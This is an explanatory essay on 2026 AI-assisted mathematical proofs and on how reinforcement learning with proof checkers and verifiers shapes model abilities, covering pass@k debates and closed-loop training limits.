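On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, but the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much the model discovered. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI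 also revised 14 others and that the model had worked on thousands of questions in all. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, found only seven relevant, and said that only one had a formal Lean verification.

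The evidence for a few individual results is much stronger. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the proof each would have found alone.

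Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which implies that no method can compute the permanent of large tables of numbers in a polynomial number of steps. The permanent of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc. Lean accepted Anthropic's proof, but the company wrote in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. People have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because Lean can confirm only that the conclusion follows.

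In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to gain any human understanding from the proof.

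OpenAI's other results include a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists OpenAI had convened accepted the proof on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says that the proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the system did something no person had done, mainly by doing more of the kind of work that people could already do.

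Models can do an enormous amount of work on a single problem. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its model for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, producing roughly 130 billion tokens, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The copies ran for a total of 880,000 hours, as many as a person would work in 440 years. Training also matters. When an earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of its developers called the result a milestone in general-purpose reinforcement learning, according to Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025).

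### How reinforcement learning uses a checker

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, r(x, y) the answer's score, and b(x) the model's average score on that question. Training adjusts the parameters in the direction

(r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x), averaged over the model's own answers,

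where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that increases the probability of y fastest. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model is right 20% of the time. Each right answer then has a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one a weight of −0.2.

This changes the target from being right as often as the writers, which minimizes log loss, to always being right, which maximizes the average score.

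A simpler method, rejection sampling, keeps the answers that pass the check and trains the model to predict them. Suppose 5% of the texts about one kind of problem work through the steps and always reach the right answer, while the other 95% give an answer immediately and are right half the time. A model that copies this distribution is right 52.5% of the time. Among its right answers, 9.5% show the steps, so training on those answers nearly doubles the share of worked solutions. Each further round doubles the odds that the model works through the steps. After ten rounds, it does so 98% of the time and is right 99% of the time.

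*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies parity problems. When worked solutions are rare in the training text, a model trained by prediction alone does badly, but further training with reinforcement learning quickly succeeds by making it write longer answers. The model had already learned from the text how to work through the problems, and reinforcement learning led it to do so more often.

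### Closed loops and outside signals

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the data processing inequality to explain why training on a model's own output sometimes works and sometimes ruins the model. Let X be the truth about some task and Mₜ the model after t rounds. In a closed loop, each model learns only from text that the one before it wrote, so

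X → Mₜ → text → Mₜ₊₁ and I(X; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Mₜ).

Information about X can therefore never grow. Now suppose that a signal S from outside the loop, such as a checker's verdict, also influences training. The new model depends on the old model and the signal together, so the inequality applies to the pair:

I(X; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Mₜ) + I(X; S | Mₜ).

The last term is what the signal adds to what the model already had. Random variation in the model's answers doesn't raise this limit, but it gives the checker different answers to choose between.

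Li and colleagues saw a closed loop fail in their own work. They trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to guess from the conversation. They then used its verdicts to train the next version. Each version accepted fewer of the same answers, until the model rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms looked reasonable, so the problem was hard to detect from the loop's own outputs.

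An outside signal can also teach the wrong thing. In another case, a judge's training data took all its correct solutions from one family of models, which wrote at length, and all its incorrect ones from another, which wrote briefly. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. Mixing the sources fixed the problem.

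One verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

A right-or-wrong verdict on a model's answer provides, on average, one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and about 0.00002 bits when it succeeds once in a million. Reinforcement learning on this kind of feedback therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often, and pretraining is the usual way to get one.

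Bits from a checker's verdict may still be more useful than bits from text. If a theorem has 1,024 equally acceptable proofs, a model that must copy a particular one has to learn ten bits about which proof the writer chose, while a checker would accept any of them. Li and colleagues think this is why skills learned from such verdicts often carry over to other subjects, although they say their theory does not prove it.

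### Checkers that only compute

This theory is difficult to apply to mathematics. The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so if we count them as part of what the model has, I(X; S | Mₜ) is zero for every mathematical question. Read literally, the inequality would then suggest that a model cannot learn anything from Lean.

A checker can give a model new information because the model can do only a limited amount of computation. For example, a model that could not multiply Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 together might assign equal probability to their being right or wrong. It would then learn one bit from the checker's verdict, which is the result of a computation the model could not do or had not done.

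For the same reason, the theorem about closed loops rules out less than it seems to. When the axioms imply the answers, H(X) is zero given the axioms, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. A model can still reason for an hour and then train itself to reach the same conclusion in a second. AlphaZero improved by imitating its own search, with only the rules of the game to determine who had won. Without any check, a model may train on its own mistakes, as the judge did, but this is a practical danger that doesn't follow from the theorem.

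The limit does hold for contingent facts, which a laboratory test can supply but a proof checker cannot. Many mathematics exercises used in reinforcement learning come with an answer key instead of a proof checker, so training on them passes on results that someone else has already worked out.

### Success in k attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it use skills that pretraining left unused. The usual evidence is a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

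pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and researchers average this over the problems in a test. Suppose a base model, meaning the model as pretraining leaves it, has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
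| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can reach more of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one comparison, both models had 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training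 makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Lucky guesses make these results harder to interpret. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved, and for most of those problems they found at least one right answer backed by valid reasoning. Another 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and a separate model judges the reasoning to be correct. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. This shows how much the choice of measure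 matters, though the result depends on how well the judging model detects bad reasoning.

A long Lean proof is nearly impossible to guess. In Epoch AI's additional tests, Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in all six attempts and another in all four, which is good evidence that it can solve them reliably. It solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. Even if the attempts were alike and independent, one success in three would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. Epoch AI did not test Astra's base model, so we can't tell from these results what reinforcement learning added.

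### Longer training

*ProRL* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reached a different conclusion from Yue and colleagues. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

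The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak, as on some logic puzzles. On several mathematics tests, where it was already strong, its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts stayed the same or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. But the starting model in *ProRL* had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows what more reinforcement learning can add, but we can learn little from it about the abilities the model had from pretraining alone.

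In theory, longer training should matter. As Li and colleagues point out, this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens answers that the model produces. A single round therefore cannot reward a method that never appears in those answers. But each update changes what the model is likely to write in the next round, and after many rounds it may regularly write things that the original model would almost never have written.

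The dispute is partly about what counts as having a skill. A language model ordinarily gives every possible token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor one would eventually print a proof of any provable theorem. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It would need about 10¹⁵ attempts on average to get the whole proof right. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model succeeds in 61% of attempts. One could say that this training only brought out 50 abilities the base model already had, or that it created the ability to prove the theorem, because getting the proof from the base model was impractical. The second description is more informative about what finite compute can produce, though even on that description the ability to do the individual steps came from pretraining.

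### Separating the two contributions

Researchers could measure the contributions of prediction and post-training more directly by pretraining a model only on text that humans wrote. This would be difficult because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and some developers deliberately add model-written solutions to pretraining data. Qwen's developers did this, so even the Qwen base models that Yue and colleagues used may reflect some of the post-training of earlier models.

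The researchers would train one copy of the model with reinforcement learning and leave another unchanged except for a few examples of the answer format. A third network, with the same design but random initial parameters, would get reinforcement learning without pretraining. All three would then attempt problems that no person had solved, using the same proof checker and the same amount of compute. The copy without reinforcement learning should also get extra attempts that use as much compute as the reinforcement learning did. Otherwise, the researchers would credit reinforcement learning with results that more searching could have achieved.

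If the copy without reinforcement learning solved the same problems, most of the skill would come from prediction, and reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the computation needed to use it. If that copy made no progress while the trained copy solved many problems, reinforcement learning would have added something that the extra searching could not replace. Testing the network without pretraining would show whether the checker was enough by itself. For long proofs, this network would almost certainly fail, because it would never produce a valid proof for the checker to reward.

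*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied small models trained from scratch on artificial word problems, so the contents of each training stage were known exactly. Reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve problems they had failed to solve in 128 attempts, but only when the practice problems were slightly harder than those they could already solve. It also enabled them to apply a method to a new kind of story, provided that pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind. In this setting, reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities, but it depended on what they had first learned from prediction.

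Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment at the scale of the systems that produced the 2026 results. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind those systems, so outsiders cannot run even the simplest part of the comparison. Even with access, giving a base model 1,000 attempts at each of the 68 Erdős problems would cost about $20 million at Epoch AI's budget of $300 per attempt. If every attempt failed, that would show only that the model's chance of solving each problem was probably below about one in 300 per attempt.
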